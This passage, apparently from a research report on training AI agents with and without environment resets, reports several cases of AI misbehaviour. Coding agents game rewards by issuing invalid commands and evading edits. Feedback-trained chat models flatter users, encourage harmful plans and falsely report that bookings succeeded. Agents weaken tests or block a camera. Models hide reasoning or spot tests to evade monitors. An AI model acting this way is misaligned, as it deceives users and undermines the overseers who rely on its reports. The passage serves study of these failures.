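Nearly all the rates above come from simulations, and an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may act differently. OpenAI's monitor found that Astra voiced this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the suspicion in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because the suspicion was so frequent and testing time was short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

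A rough bound shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and suppose that it always behaves well in those runs. If agents in deployment never suspect a test, the rate of misbehaviour there would be

measured rate / (1 − a).

The true rate is about 1.1 times the measured rate if a is 9.6%, and about twice the measured rate if a is 50.6%. Neither difference would reverse the comparison with older models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's output expressed a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

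It is hard to measure a because it includes tests the agent recognizes without saying so. If the agent recognized 99% of tests, the true rate could be 100 times the measured one. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so the absence of a stated suspicion is now weaker evidence that the agent has none.

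A model can also make the opposite error. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes that it is in a toy environment. The UK AI Security Institute points to earlier security incidents in which models from other companies declared parts of a real environment to be simulated before going beyond their assignment. Resets may cause harm most directly in this way, because an agent that has practised in thousands of disposable sandboxes might reasonably expect the next system to be disposable too. If it does, a developer would have to measure its care in deployment separately from its care in tests.

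### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The evidence on safety has the same gap as the evidence on skills: no study described here trains copies of one language model with and without resets. To fill it, researchers could give four copies the same tasks and the same amount of practice:

| Copy | Between tasks | Reward for each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reset | Success on its own task |
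| Carry-over | No reset | Success on its own task |
| Carry-over with shared reward | No reset | Success on its own task and the next nine |
| Reset with damage penalty | Reset | Success on its own task, minus a penalty for damage |

The researchers would then place all four copies in an unfamiliar workplace that nobody resets and let each work for the equivalent of several weeks. They would record damage to things the agent needs again, damage to things only other people need, and attempts to influence later tasks or users.

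If resets make agents careless, the copy with shared reward should do less of the kind of damage that would affect it later than the ordinary copy does. The damage it does to other people's files would show whether it had learned to be careful in general or only to protect its own interests. If resets keep agents from trying to influence later episodes, the same copy should also make more attempts to influence later tasks and users. The plain carry-over copy would show whether persistence teaches anything when the trainer penalizes the wrong attempt for damage. If the copy with the damage penalty were as careful as any other, developers could teach care without giving agents a stake in later episodes.

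Measuring the differences would take many runs if the tests resembled ordinary work. Distinguishing rates like Sol's 0.135% and Astra's 0.063% by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level) would take about 30,000 test runs per copy, while distinguishing rates like the two Claude Opus models' 25.0% and 8.2% would take only about 75 per copy. Researchers would therefore want tests that provoke damage often, but a model may find it easier to recognize that these are tests. OpenAI saw far more reasoning about grading in its hardest hacking test, which contained a planted temptation, than in replays of its own staff's work.

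## Where developers train on systems that cannot be reset

Some developers already train models without resets, by updating them on how customers react to their work. The customers' files, habits and opinions carry over from one interaction to the next, and the developer can't restore them to an earlier state. A customer who scores the model's work may also set its later tasks, so the model's behaviour in one episode can affect its rewards in later ones.

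### Code suggestions

The code editor Cursor has trained two models on its users. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and later renamed it Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.) The simpler model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

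Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion has a positive expected reward only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

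Cursor updates the model with the policy gradient,

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ],

where E stands for an average, θ for the weights, s for the state of the codebase, a for the model's action and R for the reward. The average has to come from the current model's own actions, so each update makes the existing data out of date. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle if they arrived evenly.

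GRPO is hard to use with live programmers because it compares several attempts from the same starting state, and a programmer reacts to a half-finished line only once. Cursor relies on its large number of requests to average out chance variation.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. With an original acceptance rate of 25%, for example, rejections would fall from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

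Tab's acceptance rate could also rise without its suggestions improving. Accepted code becomes part of the file that the model reads next, and code in the model's own style may be easier to predict. Programmers who dislike the suggestions may turn them off, leaving data only from more receptive users. Jackson and colleagues report neither effect, and their reward covers only the programmer's immediate reaction to a suggestion.

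That reaction can be ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the editor records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who is still thinking after ten seconds is therefore recorded the same way as one who dislikes the suggestion.

### A coding agent with several updates a day

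Cursor's agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and updates the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if the scores have not dropped significantly.

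Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues, who reported these results, give no margins of error and don't compare live training with the same amount of extra training in sandboxes. Live training therefore seems to have improved an already trained model, but the results don't show that it works better than extra training with resets.

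They use real users because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer. A model that plays the user introduces errors, as the studies of simulated customers found. Even the simulated computer has to closely match a real one. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that the model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment.

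Composer's environment persists indefinitely, but its training covers only a short period after each edit. Users typically react within an hour, so a fault that appears a month later comes too late to lower the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a complete result.

Composer found two ways to exploit its reward. One relied on Cursor's original practice of discarding any example that contained an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad examples.

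Composer's other exploit was to ask the user clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. This let it avoid a penalty because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Such questions are often appropriate, but the reward did not discourage Composer from asking too many. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the share of interactions with edits was falling.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to hide, because real users complain when they don't get what they wanted. In a simulator, a cheating model just gets a higher score. This argument works well for faults that users notice, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but less well for faults they can't see, such as an insecure password check that works normally.

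### Personal agents that learn from their owners

Cursor combines the reactions of many people. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that can train an agent on one person's everyday use of it. The agent runs on that person's computer, where files and conversations persist, and a server updates the agent's model.

The reward comes from whatever follows the agent's action, usually the user's next message. Another model uses that message to rate the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the most common rating becomes the reward. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", that model also turns the complaint into a short hint. The trainer then calculates which words the agent would have been more likely to produce with the hint, and makes those words more likely without it. The system updates the weights after every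 16 samples, and the agent remains available throughout.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions before the agent's opening reply met the user's preference three times in a row. They compared weight updates with two systems, Mem0 and Cognee, that store lessons outside the weights:

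| Method | Sessions, one model shared by all three | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Updating the weights was faster only when the three users shared a model. For a single user, it was no better than keeping notes. The preferences were also simple enough to state in one sentence. The teaching assistant, for example, was satisfied with any grading of at least 100 tokens.

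The simulated users had fixed preferences and began each session with a scripted message, so the experiment can't show whether such an agent would change its user. But the student's feedback trained the agent to hide its involvement from the people grading the homework, which shows that pleasing the user can work against someone else.

*CLaaS* (2026) describes a similar service that learns from single attempts during deployment and loads the new weights while the agent stays in use. Many other agents update only their notes, instructions and stored skills. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives two reasons: retraining after every session costs too much, and training on a few recent conversations can damage a model's general abilities. A change the agent makes to its notes after one task can still affect every task that follows.

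### Workplaces and the live web

A robot that learns in a workplace gets less feedback than Cursor does, and its mistakes have more serious consequences. If it drops a box behind a shelf, the box stays there until someone moves it. As part of their job, the staff would probably recover some lost objects, as the most useful resets in CRONOS did.

Help from staff would also give the robot influence over its later tasks. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps dropping heavy boxes, so the staff start giving it only light ones. Its success rate rises although it has learned nothing. A developer could detect this by testing every new version on the same mix of light and heavy boxes.

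Developers can't reset the live web, but an agent that only reads it normally leaves almost nothing behind, so it affects later attempts far less than an agent that can post, buy or send messages. Eight attempts at the same question, run within a few minutes, start from nearly the same web, so developers can compare them much as they would in a sandbox. They can also update the model as often as in ordinary training, because they don't have to release each version to users. The main problem is that websites change or block the agent.

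### How influence over later episodes returns

Most live training rewards only the immediate reaction, so a model might seem to have no reason to plan for later episodes. Krueger and colleagues tested this in two small environments where a learner could do better later by accepting a loss now.

In one example, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes exactly zero on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the current step's expected error, and the learner recovers this on the next step if the other number's variance is above 0.25.

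The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has found the link between steps, much like Carlsmith's imaginary agent that gives points to the next day's agent.

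Whether the learners exploited the link depended on the algorithm:

| Learning algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | Almost never exploited the link, in either environment |
| Population-based training | Often exploited it in both, especially with many learners and frequent selection |
| An outer learning loop that rewards the last T steps | Cooperated only when T was greater than 1 |
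| Q-learning, with no outer loop | Kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs |

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner tries to maximize only its current reward. But if one happens to cooperate, it often ends up in the good situations it created, so it scores well and gets copied. The copying therefore spreads the long-term strategy even though no learner aims for it.

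Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. Here the agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when cooperating earns 0, and most of its experience of defecting came just after it had defected, when defecting earns −1/2. This correlation between the agent's habits and the situations they produced could make cooperating look as good as defecting, without the agent needing to plan ahead.

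Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender learns to predict the click. Seeing an article type at the top makes users more interested in it, and users return more often if the top article suits them. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by getting better at prediction, by changing people's interests, or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

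In 20 paired trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but at low accuracies it changed them less. Apparently, only fairly accurate predictors could exploit the effect.

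The simulation shows that a developer can increase a model's influence over its future data by changing how it selects models, without changing the reward. It can't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers programmed how its users change. Live training may contain a similar selection step. If a company gives two versions of a model to separate groups of users for several weeks and keeps the one with better ratings, it may favour a version that has made its own group easier to please. Developers might prevent this by swapping environments between learners, which worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender, or by training on logged data that the current model cannot influence.

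### Exploiting a user within one conversation

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

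OpenAI's process was slower than Cursor's. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it tested each one before release. The update did well in the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's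 interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good, and to give more weight to testers' judgement. Such checks are harder to fit into a faster training cycle. A company with a five-hour cycle could release nine more versions in the two days OpenAI needed to recognize the problem.

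Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had produced more extreme behaviour in simulations the year before. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to exploit the users in all four settings:

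- When users in a therapy-like chat wanted to take drugs or commit violence, the model encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, the model told the user that it had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying a drug, the model left out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, the model agreed strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

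At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% were easily influenced. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice.

A short formula explains why such a small group is enough. If a share f of users is vulnerable, the model's average reward is

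(1 − f) × R_ordinary + f × R_vulnerable,

where each R is the average reward from that group. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can maximize each term separately. Exploiting the vulnerable users then raises the total however small f is, although a smaller group gives the model fewer chances to learn how. It also makes the harm hard to find, because a model that harms every vulnerable user in a group of 2% still behaves well with 98% of users.

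The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of them, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

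These experiments used no real users, and their models are now old. Each conversation started from a newly generated situation and lasted one or two turns, so nothing the model did to one user carried over to the next conversation. The model still learned to manipulate users, which supports the earlier point that resets don't stop a model from exploiting the person it is talking to.

### Changing users so that later conversations pay more

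A model exploits a user when it gets a better rating now from the person as they already are. It could also change the person so that later conversations earn better ratings. For example, it might persuade someone to distrust their friends' advice, or teach them to expect so little that they rate mediocre work highly. Unlike exploitation, this kind of influence requires something to persist between episodes.

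Most of the evidence concerns exploitation. Composer used broken commands and evasive questions to avoid penalties in the current interaction, and Williams and colleagues rewarded their model within a conversation. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but the training was too unstable to show whether a better method would produce one. The GPT-4o ratings mostly reflected single replies, although OpenAI's remark about interactions over time suggests longer-term effects may have contributed.

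The recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues is the clearest demonstration of a system changing its users, but those users are simulated with a few lines of code. None of the studies of language agents described here measures whether live training changed real people in ways that raised later rewards.

A company could measure this by randomly assigning users to one of two versions for several weeks, then moving everyone to the same third version. If one of the original versions gave better answers but didn't change its users, the two groups should soon rate the third version alike. If one group still gives higher ratings or asks for easier things, the earlier version has changed its users. Some of the difference could be harmless, because people who have learned to write clearer requests would also get better results. To tell harmless changes from harmful ones, the company would have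 to check a sample of the conversations to see whether the work was actually better.

### When developers accept persistence

Developers have reason to train on live systems when copies are poor, feedback is plentiful, single errors are cheap, and they can undo a bad update. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

| System | Are copies poor? | Is feedback plentiful? | Are single errors cheap? |
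|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab | Yes, a programmer's intentions are hard to simulate | Yes, 400 million requests a day | Yes, the programmer ignores the suggestion |
| Cursor's Composer | Only for the user | Yes, billions of tokens per cycle | Usually, but the agent can run destructive commands |
| A personal agent | Yes, for one person's habits | No, if it has only one user | It depends on what the agent can access |
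| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Not when people ask about health or drugs |
| A workplace robot | Partly | No | Often not |

The harm from a bad update depends on how many interactions occur before the developer notices. With n interactions, a chance q of an additional error in each, and harm c per error, the expected harm is n × q × c. Suppose a faulty version of Tab is live for two hours and 33 million requests, and it distracts programmers for one second in 1% of them. That adds up to about 92 hours of lost attention, but each person barely notices. Now suppose a faulty agent handles a million tasks in five hours, and in one task out of 100,000 it deletes something that takes eight hours to rebuild. The total is similar, at 80 hours, but it falls on ten people, and some of them may never recover their data.

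In all these systems, a developer that has kept the old weights can restore them, often within a day, but this does not undo what the model changed in the environment. The faulty edits stay in customers' codebases until someone finds them, and people who quarrelled with a relative on a sycophantic model's advice still have to repair the relationship. Feedback from that period also stays in the developer's records, and unless the developer removes it, the next version may learn from ratings that the faulty one helped to produce.

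## Long episodes and realistic starting states, with resets in between

An agent can practise in an environment where its actions have lasting consequences without touching a real customer's files. A developer could fill a sandbox with years of support tickets, half-finished repairs and outdated notes, let the agent work there for a simulated month, and then delete everything. The agent's mistakes would affect its work for the rest of that month, but the deletion would keep them from affecting later episodes.

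Designers can therefore choose how realistic an environment is separately from whether its state carries over between rollouts. State can carry over in an unrealistic environment too. In the prediction task by Krueger and colleagues, each guess affected the next number, but the task didn't resemble any workplace.

A developer who keeps the reset can still change an episode's starting state, how many tasks it contains, what the agent remembers afterwards, and what the grader checks. These options go further than resetting only the scenes a robot can't recover, because they also change what the agent practises between resets.

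### Starting from a used environment

The simplest change is to alter the starting-state distribution, ρ, so that each attempt begins from a snapshot of an environment in which people or agents have already worked. The trainer makes eight copies of the snapshot, so all eight attempts begin with the same stale notes and the same broken build, and GRPO can compare them as usual. According to Huang and colleagues, developers on DeepSeek's platform can already start a full virtual machine, such as an Android device, from a prepared snapshot.

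Most of the extra work is in making the snapshots. Someone has to let an environment accumulate clutter, save it, write a task that makes sense in it, and check that the clutter hasn't made the task impossible.

A small share of such starts could make a large difference. Suppose 10% of a deployed agent's tasks begin with someone's half-finished work, but only 0.1% of its training attempts do. The ratio of these two shares, which works like the mismatch coefficient described earlier, is 100. If the trainer starts 5% of attempts from such snapshots, the ratio falls to 2.

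*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft sandbox that simulates office work such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. A task may start with an earlier support ticket, a failed payment or an approval record already in the database, so an agent can't just open a new ticket every time.

However, these histories are short and tidy. Each simulated business has 72 to 231 database rows. The researchers also removed tasks with inconsistent starting states and checked that records in different systems agreed. This makes grading fair, but it excludes the situation agents found hardest in ClawForge, where an existing entry was wrong and needed replacing.

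Snapshots can also let an agent's behaviour in one episode affect its later tasks, despite the resets. This happens when the trainer saves states from the agent's own attempts and uses them as later starting points. An agent that tends to leave easy bugs behind will then get easier starts. The trainer can avoid this by taking snapshots from the work of people or of a model it is not training.

An agent that starts from a used environment learns to deal with a mess, but it has no reason to avoid making one unless the effects of its own mistakes last long enough to reduce its reward.

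### Several tasks in one episode

Suppose an agent works through ten bug reports in one repository, and the trainer resets the repository only after the tenth. The trainer credits the actions in task k with all the reward from then on:

G_k = r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_10.

A careless edit in task 1 that breaks task 4 now lowers the return for task 1.

The results from FeatureArc give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Agents there passed 70.2% of stages after a success and 22.6% after a failure. Let D be the number of later passes that a failure costs. The next stage is 0.476 less likely to pass, and if it fails for this reason, the same loss repeats, so

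D = 0.476 × (1 + D),

which gives D ≈ 0.91. In a long episode with summed reward, a failed stage would cost the agent about 1.9 points instead of 1. This assumes, as before, that the earlier failure causes the whole difference between the two rates.

The CRONOS robots that practised with four tasks between resets became better at doing four tasks in a row, although more varied object positions may explain part of the gain.

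Long episodes make training slower and noisier. At 17.4 minutes per task, ten tasks take almost three hours, because the agent has to do them in order. Huang and colleagues report that a training job can lose its GPUs while rollouts are still running, so the platform has to preserve the rollouts' state until the job resumes. A three-hour episode is more likely to be interrupted this way than a short one.

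The noise comes from adding up rewards. If each task is an independent coin toss, the total reward for ten tasks has ten times the variance of the reward for one. The trainer then needs about ten times as many episodes to tell whether one action in the first task helped.

Attempts also become harder to compare. Eight copies of the episode start from the same repository, but by task 5 they contain eight different codebases, so their average result on that task no longer estimates the value of any one state. A trainer could save the repository at the start of task 5 and run several continuations from there, as in the branching method of He and colleagues, but each continuation takes more compute.

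### Linked attempts at the same task

Another approach resets the environment after every attempt but lets the agent remember what happened. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LaMer. It uses meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent to get better at learning from experience in a new task.

In LaMer, the agent gets up to three attempts at a task, all from the same initial state. If an attempt fails, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. It begins the next attempt with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. After a success or the third failure, the trainer clears this memory too.

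The reward also links the attempts. An action in attempt n earns its return within that attempt, g, plus a discounted share of what later attempts earn:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ γ^(m−n) g⁽ᵐ⁾, summed over the later attempts m.

Jiang and colleagues set γ to 0.6 by default. Suppose a success is worth 1 point and we ignore discounting within an attempt. The first attempt then earns 1 if it succeeds, 0.6 if the agent first succeeds on the second attempt, and 0.36 if it first succeeds on the third. The agent therefore does best by succeeding immediately, but a failure that reveals something useful is worth more than one that doesn't.

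The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper and Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried:

| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | Ordinary, up to three | LaMer, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
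| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Extra attempts barely helped the ordinary agent, which tended to repeat itself. LaMer's agent tried more varied approaches, and its success rate rose by 13 to 30 percentage points between its first and third attempts. Reflection alone doesn't explain this gain, since the untrained model solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when asked to reflect, compared with 12.9% without reflections.

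The skill also carried over to new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. The agent trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the agent trained the ordinary way.

LaMer used the same number of attempts per update as ordinary training but took about twice as long, because linked attempts can't run in parallel.

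The method gives agents practice at using notes, a skill they need in persistent settings. In MineSweeper, agents that kept only their reflections succeeded 80.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% for agents that also kept the full record. But the reset between attempts erases all damage, so the agent can explore recklessly and lose only the current attempt. In MineSweeper, it can click on a mine, note where the mine was, and start again with the same board. An agent that explored a live database this way could delete the customer table and would have no reset to restore it. LaMer's lower first-attempt scores on two of the three tasks matter because a deployed agent may not get a second attempt.

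### Scoring everything the agent leaves behind

A trainer can make damage costly even when each episode contains only one task, by checking the whole environment before the reset. ThinkingBox does this. It compares the final database with the one that a correct solution would produce, and the reward is

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m,

where each check c is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. One failure makes the whole reward zero. Checks fail if a required change is missing, but also if the agent creates a duplicate record or alters an unrelated one. In the earlier burger example, an empty cart earned half marks for containing no onions. If the grader multiplied the two conditions instead of averaging them, the cart would earn nothing.

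The reset helps make this check reliable. Every attempt starts from the same database and only the agent can change it, so the agent must have caused any difference at the end. In a live system, colleagues would be making changes at the same time.

An all-or-nothing reward is hard to learn from if the agent almost always fails. Li, Ko and colleagues therefore tested candidate tasks on the untrained model, Qwen3.8-27B. They kept 187 tasks that they estimated it would solve 8% to 90% of the time. They then trained the model with GRPO for 50 updates, each using 18 groups of eight attempts, or about 7,200 attempts in all.

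In one example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks an agent to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to a cheaper room. Company policy allows the switch only with a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller that everything was done. The trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20.

PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the project, gives the results on 507 tasks that the model had not practised, with 20 attempts at each:

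| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes. Consistency matters where nothing resets, because an occasional failure stays in the records. It is also hard to achieve, since an agent needs a success rate of about 97% on a task to have an even chance of passing it 20 times in a row. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, a smaller share than the trained model, but passed 231 tasks every time.

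The results don't show how much the strict scoring contributed. The model had also practised similar office work, and PyTorchKR points out that the project's documentation describes the test as new tasks from the same business areas. Isolating the effect of the scoring would require training a second model on the same 187 tasks with a reward that ignores unrelated changes.

Another limitation is that the grader checks only the database on 477 of the 507 test tasks, so an agent can make the right changes, misreport them to the customer and still pass. Training with only such checks would not reward an agent for reporting its work honestly.

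ThinkingBox also requires each task to have a single correct final state. This suits a refund, but a bug may have hundreds of acceptable fixes. For coding tasks, a grader could fail any attempt that changes files outside a permitted list. It would still miss damage within the permitted files that no test detects, such as changes that make the code harder to extend.

### How a longer episode rewards influence

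An agent trained on the summed reward across tasks learns not to break later tasks, but it also learns to make them easier by any means that works.

The earlier example of eight attempts at a bug can be changed to a long episode in which the agent receives eight bug reports in one codebase. Its reward is the number of tasks it passes. Eight copies of the agent run the episode. Seven work normally and pass three tasks each. The eighth fails task 1, spends task 2 weakening the tests that all later tasks use, and passes the remaining six. The average total is 3.375, so GRPO gives the eighth copy an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. If the environment had been reset after every task, weakening the tests would have earned the eighth copy nothing.

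Good engineering can produce the same rewards, so the total reward can't distinguish the two strategies. If the eighth copy had spent task 2 writing a debugging tool that made the other bugs easy to fix, it would also have scored 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

The longer the episode, the more incentive the agent has to sacrifice the current task in order to influence later ones. Suppose it gives up a 37.5% chance of passing the current task. If one task remains, the agent gains overall only if its chance of passing that task rises by more than 37.5 percentage points, but if seven remain, a rise of about 5.4 points on each is enough.

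*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind that produced this behaviour. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. When the reward for the code was also used to train the test-writing, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

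In another experiment, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. With a short optimisation horizon, where training counted only rewards a few steps ahead, the agent did as intended. With a longer horizon, it used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole for a double reward.

The paper's remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). In the example of the eight bugs, the reward for the actions in task 2 would be the result of task 2 plus an overseer's rating of how useful those actions look for the future. The results of tasks 3 to 8 would not count. Weakening the tests would then increase the reward only if the overseer approved of it, while writing the debugging tool could still earn a good rating.

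MONA gives up some of the benefit of long episodes. If an edit in task 1 breaks task 4 in a way the overseer didn't foresee, the agent doesn't learn to avoid it. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, and it can still cheat within a single step. The overseer can't fill these gaps by looking at results, because cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

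### The designs side by side

The table treats each design separately and assumes that resets are complete where they occur:

| Design | Main cost | Are attempts comparable? | Realism | Does training reward influence over later tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reset before every task | Creating sandboxes, and copying live systems | Yes | Low | No |
| Used starting states | Making and checking snapshots | Yes | The agent meets other people's mess, but not its own | No, unless its own attempts supply the snapshots |
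| Many tasks per episode | Long runs and noisy rewards | Only at the start of the episode | The agent's own mistakes last for several tasks | Yes, until the episode ends |
| Linked attempts | About twice the training time in LaMer | The environment is the same, but notes differ after the first attempt | Notes last, but damage doesn't | Yes, through notes, until the last attempt |
| Scoring the whole final state | Specifying what may and may not change | Yes | Damage counts, but only if it is visible at the end of the task | No |
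| Full persistence | Holding state and repairing damage | No | High | It can, with no fixed end |

Developers can combine these designs. ThinkingBox already pairs used starting states with whole-state scoring, and neither gives an agent a reason to influence later tasks. To let the agent practice repairing mistakes like its own, a developer could also save flawed work from an older, frozen version of the agent and start new attempts from there. The current agent's actions would not affect which errors it met next.
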